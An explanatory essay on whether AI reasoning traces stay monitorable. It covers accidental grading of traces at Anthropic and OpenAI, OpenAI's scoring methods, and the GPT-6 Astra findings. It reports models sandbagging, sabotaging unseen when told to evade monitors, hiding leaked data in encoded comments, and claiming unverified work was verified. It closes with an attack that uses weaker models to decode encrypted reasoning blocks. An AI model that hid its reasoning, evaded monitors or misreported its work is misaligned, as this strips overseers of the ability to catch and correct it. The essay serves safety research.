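Anthropic asked METR to review a draft of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had received no negative reward directly on its trace for reasoning about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

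In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their traces. It described internal miscommunications that had become clear only because of METR's questions. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, so this was not quite the same kind of accident as the later ones. The company had already moved away from the practice for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It also says the report and its reviews helped support training changes that should make traces more faithful and easier to monitor.

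METR thought the pressure weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with deceptive motives would need a strategy for hiding them, and that Opus 4 was very unlikely to devise one without writing anything down. METR replied that a model might keep quiet about misaligned goals without any strategy, either because doing so came naturally or because reinforcement learning had made it a habit. The delivery agent would not have to plan to leave out its admission if training had already made that sentence improbable.

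The two organisations also disagreed about what the training records showed. During training, the number of cheats Anthropic caught in Opus 4's code and the number of mentions of cheating it caught in the model's traces fell at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR did not find this obvious, and METR seems right, because both counts cover only what Anthropic caught. They would also fall together if the model learned, at the same pace, to stop mentioning its cheats and to prefer cheats that the code checks missed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

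### Anthropic's 8% error

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card on 5 December to clarify that it had continued not to train on reasoning traces. In its February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly give them an incentive to make their reasoning look a particular way.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the Opus 4.6 system card had already disclosed one exception, a technical error that exposed reasoning traces to the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

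In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's attempts during reinforcement learning, the code that calculated the reward had access to the trace, and in some cases a preference model did too. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the assurance Anthropic gave in February was wrong at the time. The April update repeats the assurance with the word "generally" added.

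Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets. One hint comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A similar test showed no clear change. Mythos Preview is also more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain the increase. A reader of Redwood Research's post wondered whether the model's control over its traces differs between software engineering and the three affected kinds of task. A comparison would be useful, although a habit learned in one kind of task can spread to others.

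Redwood Research did not treat the episode as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic relied little on readable traces when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting the traces had not been a top priority. Redwood was more worried that the error had happened again, because a company that could not keep graders away from traces after finding one such error might make the same kind of mistake with a safeguard it did rely on.

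### How a grader comes to read the trace

Redwood Research could only speculate about what had gone wrong inside Anthropic, but its explanation is plausible. Reinforcement learning uses many environments, each with a set of tasks, the tools to do them and the code to score them. Many groups build these environments in parallel. Any group can make the mistake, and perhaps nobody is responsible for checking all the environments. The group that built the delivery task might pass only the edited files to the test runner, while a group working on office tasks passes the entire transcript to a preference model because that is the easiest way to include the agent's instructions. The office environment would still run normally and produce sensible scores, so nothing would draw attention to the fault.

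The simplest check is to read exactly what the graders received in a random sample of attempts. Redwood Research suggests that 100 would probably have been enough to catch the larger error, provided that the person reading them knew that traces were not supposed to be there. The arithmetic bears this out. If 8% of attempts are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

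0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,000. For an error that affects 0.01% of attempts, the same sample would miss it 99 times in 100, and an auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a single case. Redwood therefore suggests that some audits concentrate on the parts of training with the most influence on the finished model, such as the end.

A computer can do a different check on a much larger scale. It takes a finished attempt, changes only the trace, and has the grader score the attempt again. In the delivery example, the edited function and the closing message would stay the same, but "I'll return the expected charge for each of those" would become "Let me look at the tests again". Model graders do not always give the same score to the same text, so the developer also has to score the unchanged attempt several times. If changing the trace shifts the score by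 more than this ordinary variation, the trace is reaching the grader.

The check's reliability depends on the substitutions. Most changes to a trace might have no effect on a grader's score, even if an admission of cheating would change it a lot. If neither version of the trace contained an admission, the score would stay the same and the developer would wrongly conclude that the reasoning did not affect the score. The substitutions should therefore include the kinds of remark that the developer most wants to preserve.

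Redwood Research estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The checks are harder before the first training run, when the developer may not yet have a representative sample of environments, but they could have protected Mythos Preview, which came after the other two models.

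### What a developer does with an alarm

Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, but it does act on what they find. To limit the selection pressure this creates, it keeps the situations where monitors raise alarms, the tests and the training data separate. Suppose a monitor catches the delivery agent special-casing the tests. Anthropic's engineers would write a small, fixed test that recreates the problem, then create new training data that resembles neither this test nor the situation that raised the alarm. They would evaluate their changes using only the fixed test, not the monitor, so the monitor's later reports would still be fairly independent evidence of whether the agent has improved.

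Anthropic followed a similar approach when early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures to finish tasks, such as gaining access they should not have had. It added training environments that penalized this behaviour but did not reward completing the task. With such a reward, the model could have earned the most by finishing the task through a less noticeable version of the same behaviour. Some of these environments began after the misbehaviour had happened and trained the model to admit what had gone wrong.

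### OpenAI's investigation

Redwood Research ended its criticism of Anthropic by praising OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its own traces free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that model graders had been able to read the traces of several recent models during reinforcement learning. It found this by building a system that automatically detects graded traces and running it on past training runs. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, answered the reviewers' most important questions in the published version, and argued that the error had probably done little damage.

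OpenAI's evidence was of four kinds:

- It compared graders that could read the trace with graders that could not. The two agreed with each other about as often as two trace-blind graders with slightly different prompts.
- It tracked a monitorability score across the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
- It reran the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
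- It deliberately let graders read traces in several experiments and looked for changes in the traces, for instance whether they came to sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the properties it examined. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure fell on more samples than in any of the released models.

The score could have stayed steady even if the faulty graders made the traces harder to monitor, because another change during training might have made them easier to monitor. The rerun, presumably with the fault corrected, addresses this possibility by giving a direct comparison. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had only the steady score and the indirect evidence, even though readable traces matter more for that model because it reasons at greater length.

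Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about the affected models after learning that graders had read their traces. OpenAI's investigation had ruled out a large, obvious effect, but Redwood was still unsure whether there were effects that were small by all of these measures and still important.

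### A disclosure too rare to notice

Redwood Research gives an example. OpenAI reported that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model mentions in its trace that it wants power for itself, and that the grader gives a worse score in exactly these cases and ignores the trace everywhere else. The share of all attempts in which the trace affects the score is then

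1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (Redwood gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That would be the answer if the model mentioned its goal in 1% of the affected attempts.)

Comparing graders would not reveal this. Redwood supposes that two trace-blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of attempts, or 3,000 in a sample of 100,000. A grader that reacted to the rare remarks would add about 100 disagreements, and a small change in prompt wording could easily make as much difference. The monitorability score would not reveal it either, because the rest of the model's reasoning would be as open as before. But during training, the model could learn to stop mentioning its goal.

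Whether 15 attempts in a million are enough to teach the model this depends on the total number of attempts. OpenAI treats the amount of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million of them belonged to attempts where the trace changed the score. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, that is 15,000 attempts. For comparison, lukemarks and colleagues changed what a small model wrote in its traces with runs of 10,000 attempts, but their penalty applied throughout each run, whereas the penalized attempts in OpenAI's run would be scattered among a billion others.

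Redwood assumes that this dilution matters little, so weak pressure over a long run has about the same effect as strong pressure over a proportionately shorter one. This follows from the simplest form of the training algorithm if each update is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but suspects that the teams who train frontier models know much more. If it holds, the leftover pressure in a frontier run could exceed the total pressure in almost any published experiment on how quickly training spoils a reasoning trace.

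OpenAI's deliberate experiments are the best reply to this, since they applied pressure to more samples than the accident did. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI had examined. But a model may learn to stop mentioning a rare goal at a different speed than it learns to sound more confident, and Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties more like mentioning a rare goal. One way would be to train a model to sometimes confess to a harmless invented goal, let a grader penalize the confessions at a very low rate, and count how many attempts it takes before they disappear.

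Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed this sort of remark. OpenAI staff told Redwood this was unlikely but could not say why. They may have had good reason, since people and monitors at OpenAI checked many traces during training and would probably have noticed a model that mentioned seeking power in one of every thousand attempts, though they might not have noticed the loss of something less striking.

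Even in this scenario, the traces would keep much of their value. A model that had stopped mentioning its goal would probably still have to reason in writing about any complicated harmful act, and a monitor could catch it then. But the developer would lose the early warning that the model had such a goal, and would be more likely to train the next model on its text.

How convincing OpenAI's evidence is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research finds the case very reasonable if OpenAI's unexplained statements are taken to be sound. The case is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects that OpenAI reported only favourable results, and OpenAI would have to publish more to convince that reader.

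### Traces passed on from older models

Correcting the graders does not necessarily give the next model clean traces. Before reinforcement learning, a developer often trains a new model to imitate transcripts written by an older one. For a request x and an old trace c, the update is

update = ∇ log p(c|x)

This is the same term as in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every trace the developer chose to copy. Imitation therefore makes the old model's habits more likely, whether or not anyone scores them. If a faulty grader had taught an earlier delivery agent to write "Let me look at the tests again" instead of its admission, its successor would start with that habit. The successor's own training would not restore the candour if candid and bland traces earned the same rewards.

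Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic said the same of Opus 4.6. So the pressure that METR asked about in 2025 may still have some influence on models trained after Anthropic changed its practice. Redwood Research has the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on the outputs of their predecessors. Redwood expects that some of the older models' faults will be very hard to find in retrospect.

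The choice of transcripts can add to the problem. Anthropic disclosed that filters with access to the traces had selected some of the transcripts used for Mythos Preview. Suppose an older delivery agent special-cased the tests in 100 transcripts and admitted it in 20 of them. A filter that detects cheating only through admissions discards those 20 and keeps the other 80. The new model is then trained on fewer examples of cheating, but in all of them the agent cheats without admitting it.

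One reader of Redwood's review argued that training a new model to imitate an older model's traces might make the new model's traces less candid, even if the older ones were good, because the new model could learn that its reasoning ought to look tidy. The reader was unsure how much this mattered, since a model that had never seen a trace would have to start from the way it writes ordinary answers, which might not be much better.

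### Reasoning that turns up in the output

Models sometimes write their reasoning outside the markers meant for it. Mythos Preview, for example, occasionally writes text that reads like a reasoning trace in messages to the user. Graders are supposed to read those messages, and penalizing one can cause a strong form of feedback spillover because the penalized text is itself reasoning. Anthropic warns that this could make the model's traces more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets.

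Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover has done more harm than the accidents. His impression is that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks Anthropic's training is a large part of the reason, but that the main one is that Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning trace and its output. He also suspects that the older transcripts contribute, since some may show a model that has clearly worked something out without writing it down. These are guesses, and nobody has published an experiment that separates the possible causes.

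Greenblatt expects such pressure to remove mostly what a model does not need to write down, such as the delivery agent's admission. The usual checks would not prevent this loss, because a grader that penalizes reasoning in the output reads only what its developer intended. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research advises activists and company staff not to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from traces. It thinks spillover and inheritance could easily have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading of reasoning in a small share of attempts.

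## Is hidden reasoning still informative in current models?

Developers can measure how much current models' traces reveal, however much spillover, inherited transcripts and accidental grading have affected them. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations for this purpose, covering 24 environments. It also tracked a score of this kind when it investigated its accidental grading.

### How OpenAI scores a trace

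In an intervention test, the experimenters change the task, for instance by adding a comment listing the three expected charges to the delivery agent's test file. If the agent then special-cases the tests more often, a monitor reading its trace should detect the comment's influence. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. Human experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor must work out which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the experimenters separately measure a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict the result.

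The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose the delivery agent makes 100 attempts and special-cases the tests in 20 of them. The monitor flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest attempts, so it scores 16/20 × 72/80 = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged nothing would score 0 × 1 = 0, and one that flagged half the attempts at random would score about 0.25, the most that guessing can be expected to achieve.

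In an intervention test, the model might have behaved the same way without the change, so OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Suppose the change is an added comment, and the agent special-cases the tests in 15 of 30 attempts with the comment and 6 of 30 without it. The comment raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.5, so it accounts for only (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of the special-casing that occurs when it is present. The score allows for this, since a good monitor would not attribute the other 40% to the comment.

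Chance can also create an apparent effect. If the comment made no difference, the attempts that included it would still show more special-casing about half the time, and the monitor would lose points for missing an influence that did not exist. Guan and colleagues, who released most of OpenAI's datasets and its scoring code in April 2026, corrected for this by splitting the attempts. They used 18 of the 30 in each group to decide whether the effect was large enough to count (more than 1.96 times its standard error) and the other 12 to calculate the score. This way, the chance differences that make a problem qualify don't also affect its score.

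The correction changed one result, from a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. With the new method, OpenAI could not report a score after about step 600 because too few problems showed a real effect. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so the old score had been measuring noise.

### Longer reasoning and more training

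OpenAI found that traces were easier to monitor when models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the trace than with the actions and output alone. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on a test of whether traces reveal that a model has given a moral judgement to please the user.

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability on average rose at first and then stayed roughly level. Monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, where traces grew shorter and less revealing as training went on. OpenAI cautioned that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

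A developer can make a model's reasoning somewhat easier to monitor by using more computing power. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and found that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a large one reasoning briefly, with a more revealing reasoning trace. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one fell well off the trend, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

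Follow-up questions are another way to get more text to monitor. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the trace the model wrote before replying. This helped, especially when the original trace was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the reply, which suggests that models admit more in their hidden reasoning than in their replies.

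### When the answer conceals what the trace admits

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (the safety document published with the model) describes tests that give the model broken tools or impossible coding tasks. In the cases OpenAI reviewed that a monitor had missed, the model recognised in its reasoning trace that the tools were unavailable. It often treated this as temporary, considered a workaround or planned to be open about it, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished. The older GPT-5.5 had more often written in its trace that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which a monitor could easily catch.

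A related test covers promises to keep working after the conversation ends, which the model cannot keep. GPT-5.6 Sol often planned in its traces to avoid such promises, then made subtle ones in its answers anyway. The evidence is very thin because each of the model's scores rests on only two to five such promises, so one extra detection raises the true positive rate by 20 to 50 percentage points. OpenAI gives no count for the cases with broken tools or impossible tasks.

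A case from OpenAI's internal use is closer to the delivery agent case. According to a summary by OpenAI's monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had done neither. When challenged, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it.

In the tests with broken tools, a monitor has to read both the trace and the answer to see the mismatch between them. A monitor that reads only the trace may find an honest plan and pass it, while one that reads only the answer sees what looks like completed work. The fault is more in the answer than in the trace, and GPT-5.6 Sol's traces were on average about as monitorable as GPT-5.5's.

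### Can a model write its trace to order?

A model might also shape its trace deliberately. The low controllability scores mentioned earlier come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026. The researchers combined questions from five existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace to make more than 13,000 tasks. For example, a model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the share of its traces that follow the instructions.

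The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their traces that they were failing to follow it but still did not comply. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts improved scores on the instructions used in the search, but not much on new ones. Control also declined as traces got longer, and in one small open-weight model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

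Low scores are reassuring because a model that deliberately hides something from a monitor has to control what it writes while still doing its work. If it can't avoid a word when a user asks it to, it probably can't keep a whole plan out of its trace either. This inference is weakest for remarks the model never needed to write. For example, the delivery agent might find it easier to leave out one admission than to reason in lowercase. Low control also doesn't help if training has already removed the admission. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are only a proxy and that it doesn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

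They did not. OpenAI began reporting controllability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and two later cards show how it changed:

| Model | Traces of about 5,000 tokens | Traces of 750–1,250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 60.9% |

The two columns come from different cards and use somewhat different sets of tasks, so the figures are best compared within each column. In one example, GPT-6 Astra alternated capital and small letters through an entire physics calculation. In another, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

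### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists the model's reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, comparing Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decline came from shorter traces, including many that were empty or nearly so. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but on two others it remained. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's medical answers, but its trace contained what looked like independent reasons for them. Astra also used milder language about cheating. On impossible coding tasks, it often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the rule. The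 delivery agent's equivalent would be "I'll move the expected charges into a lookup table."

Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. The card cites results from the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In these cases, a monitor can read only the model's actions. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when monitors read actions alone, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics and image captions. Overall, a monitor with access to everything still did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

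OpenAI then told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could sandbag without triggering monitors designed to detect it, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's production system didn't rank high enough to alert the security team. A stricter monitor that read the whole attempt caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

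OpenAI nonetheless considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A less revealing trace could also reduce the number of flags, so this comparison is slightly less reassuring than it looks. The problem is probably small for serious violations, since a monitor can usually detect from the actions alone that an agent has deleted someone's data. It matters more for subtle deception or deliberately poor work.

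OpenAI has not explained the change. It is fairly confident that the cause was not significant direct grading of traces, and quite confident that it was not the model's architecture. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study found in a small model. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss beyond some limit without new ways to check its models' alignment, but it has not said what that limit is. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, warned against a race into unmonitorability.

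### Does more control mean less disclosure?

In Astra, control over the trace rose while monitorability fell, but both changes could result from its greater ability to work without writing anything down. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) examined the link more directly in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* by making a model more controllable. They took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on 15,000 mathematical problems, had another model rewrite each trace in the voice of a character, such as a patiently sceptical Sherlock Holmes, and trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces. None of the training examples involved hiding anything.

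The trained model became better at obeying quite different instructions about its trace, and also less open. When the researchers gave it a second, covert task alongside its main one, it often did the second without mentioning it in the trace. With no instruction to conceal anything, g-mean² averaged 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the trained one across these tests. When the trained model was told to hide the second task, its score dropped to 0.22. Its traces were shorter than the original's, but the difference in scores remained among traces of similar length.

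Tasks that required written reasoning were harder to conceal. Without a hiding instruction, the trained model's monitorability was 0.07 below the original's on covert physics problems it could not solve without writing out its reasoning, and 0.16 below on those it could. With a second model, Kimi-K2.6, monitorability approached 1 on long sequences of actions. Yong and colleagues don't know why training a model to imitate characters would make its reasoning less revealing. The training also reduced the model's mathematical accuracy. The researchers supplied the covert tasks, so the experiment does not show that the model would pursue hidden aims of its own.

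It does suggest that a provider should be wary of letting users dictate the form of hidden reasoning. A customer might reasonably want the delivery agent to reason in the voice of a senior engineer, or in very few words. Training the agent to comply would be much like the training Yong and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, and the customer would never see the resulting text. The provider could apply the customer's preferences to the summary instead. A more direct danger is that a customer could ask for a trace that never mentions the tests. Most of the models in OpenAI's March study would have failed to produce one, but Astra might well succeed.

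Developers can also use a model's control over its trace to make the trace more informative. When Yong and colleagues instructed the trained model to state any hidden objective or outside influence in its trace, monitorability recovered on most tests and exceeded the original model's on one. A provider could therefore reserve such instructions for itself. This would help with a model that omits things out of habit, but would be a poor defence against one that was trying to deceive. Controllability may also pass from one model to another. Yong and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which models trained on the traces of a more controllable model became more controllable themselves, which matters to any developer who begins training new models on old transcripts.

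### Training the trace to match the output

OpenAI's policy is to avoid training the trace directly and to measure how it changes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose training it, arguing that ordinary training does not ensure that a trace keeps the information a monitor will need. They add a separate training stage that rewards the model for traces that reveal more about the output, using a measure from their earlier work. This stage uses no monitor, no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no reward for the task itself.

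For each request x, the model makes several attempts. An attempt with trace c and output o receives the reward

reward = [log p(o|x,c) − log p̄(o|x)] ÷ length of o

Here p̄(o|x) is the average probability of that output across all the traces in the group. Suppose the delivery agent makes four attempts, and only the first trace describes the special-casing. The special-cased function has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the difference in logarithms is log(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If the first trace had instead been "Let me look at the tests again" and made the special-casing no more likely than the others did, the difference would have been zero. The probability of any exact piece of code is far smaller than in this example, but only the ratio matters. The most informative quarter of traces in each group all receive the same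 reward, which directs training towards the less informative ones.

If trained on the reward alone, the model could learn a private code. The agent might write "Let me look at the tests again" before special-casing them and "Let me check the tests again" before an honest repair. The trace would then predict the output perfectly but be useless to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model when a given trace leads to different outputs than it would in the original model. The two sentences lead to much the same outputs in the original model, so the penalty discourages giving them different meanings. The reward updates only the trace, and the penalty updates only the output.

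They tried the method on three models whose traces had deteriorated. One was a small model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. Hidden tests showed when it was cheating:

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Honest solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
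| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both parts of the method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. The reward alone would give a higher g-mean² (about 0.44 against 0.36, calculated from these averages), but with many more false alarms and fewer than half as many honest solutions. Much of the improvement came from the model changing its behaviour and moving towards traces that already led to correct code.

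The second model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to keep its reasons out of its trace. After training with the method, it denied defects in 24.5% of relevant attempts, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The third, gpt-oss-120b, had lost some monitorability when the researchers trained it to write shorter traces. It recovered 56% of the loss on one set of science questions but only 24% on a mathematics test, while keeping most of the reduction in length. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is therefore generous. The original loss was also small, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale for the science questions.

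Anwar and colleagues also trained undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether the model's answer would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates in g-mean²) rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

The main risk is that the model might learn to write traces that look informative while keeping the ability to conceal its reasoning, which is why OpenAI advised against training traces at all. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can rule this out. Their reward at least doesn't give the model a particular monitor to fool, and gpt-oss-120b showed no meaningful increase in control over its traces after they accounted for length.

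Another weakness is that a trace can be informative about the output without revealing misbehaviour. The delivery agent could earn a good reward by drafting its closing message in the trace, including the false claim, because the draft would make the message easy to predict. A monitor that read "I'll say I fixed a rounding error" might be able to predict the message without learning anything about the three fixed charges.

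OpenAI's 2026 guideline against letting automated graders see traces seems to exclude Anwar and colleagues' method, because its reward depends on the trace even though no separate grader reads it. But OpenAI also says in the Astra card that it is investigating training that encourages monitorability without encouraging obfuscation. A developer would need to know whether the gains persist after further reinforcement learning and under pressure to evade a monitor before using the method on a frontier model. Anwar and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

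## How does hidden reasoning leak?

Customers who use a reasoning model through an API often hold a copy of its hidden trace that they cannot read. Suppose the delivery agent runs through an API, and the customer's own software edits the files and runs the tests. Whenever the tests finish, the software sends the results to the provider in a new request. The provider may have kept nothing from earlier requests, either to save storage or because the customer asked it not to retain data. The agent would then lose its notes on the repairs it had already tried, so the provider sends an encrypted copy of the trace with each reply. The customer's software returns this encrypted reasoning block with its next request, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can continue.

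The encryption keeps the customer from reading or altering the trace. Each block includes a code that the provider computes from the contents with a secret key. If a customer changes anything in the encrypted text, the code no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. Without this check, a customer could rewrite the agent's reasoning and steer what it does next. But the check establishes only that the provider made the block, so a genuine block can still pass in a conversation where it doesn't belong.

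### Blocks in the wrong conversation

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic would accept encrypted reasoning blocks outside their original context. Both accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in other sessions and under other accounts, so he concluded that each provider probably used one key for all its customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number appeared in the reply when Green sent the block to a new session under a different account. However, the models mostly did not disclose anything he had told them not to reveal. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

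*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) went much further that summer. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but it is easier to get cheaper models to comply. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and got the weaker one to write out the contents. This worked with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although no other Claude model could read blocks from Anthropic's Fable 5. The strong model's safeguards didn't prevent the attack because that model never received a suspicious request.

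The attack was possible because blocks worked across sessions and models. An attacker could therefore decode the strongest model's traces by giving its blocks to the most compliant model that could read them. Blocks also worked across users, so an attacker could decode a stranger's traces as well as their own.

The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider billed. They tested each model on 120 programming problems. In an accompanying post, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of recovered to billed tokens of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of traces within 5% of the billed length. This is good evidence that little was missing, but weaker evidence that every word was right, because texts of equal length can differ in wording.

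### Private data in published sessions

Developers sometimes publish complete records of an agent's work, including encrypted blocks, so that others can study or continue it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. Using language models to classify the contents, they found 367 distinct items of personal data, such as names and addresses, and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. These totals include benchmark sessions, some of which gave the agent an invented person's details. Without the benchmarks, their breakdown shows 204 items of personal data and 126 credentials.

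Confirmed leaks appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but in 4.9% of the sessions. The true figures may be higher, because a second classifier checked only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks that the first had flagged.

Of the 330 personal details and credentials found in the hidden reasoning from ordinary sessions, 301 also appeared elsewhere in the published record, so the leak is less serious than the totals suggest. The overlap also supports the accuracy of the decoding, since a weaker model given only a block could hardly guess a random key that matched the one in the visible text.

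The other 29 appeared only in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model had brought some of these in from its memory, or that users had deleted them from the visible text before publishing. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause. If a customer asked the delivery agent to remove all passwords from the repository, the agent might first list them in its trace. The customer would then publish a clean repository along with an encrypted list of everything removed from it. Since customers can't edit a block, the researchers advise them to delete all blocks before sharing a session and to treat secrets in sessions already shared as exposed.

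### Copying a model from its reasoning

A competitor could use recovered traces for distillation, that is, to train its own model. Providers give this risk as one reason for hiding the traces. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would have cost about $720. They did not train a model on the decoded traces and rely on other studies for evidence that distillation would work.

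Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much reasoning traces help in training another model, using DeepSeek's R1, whose traces are public. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 of R1's responses. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 43.7% after training on R1's full traces and answers, and 24.0% after training on answers and summaries instead.

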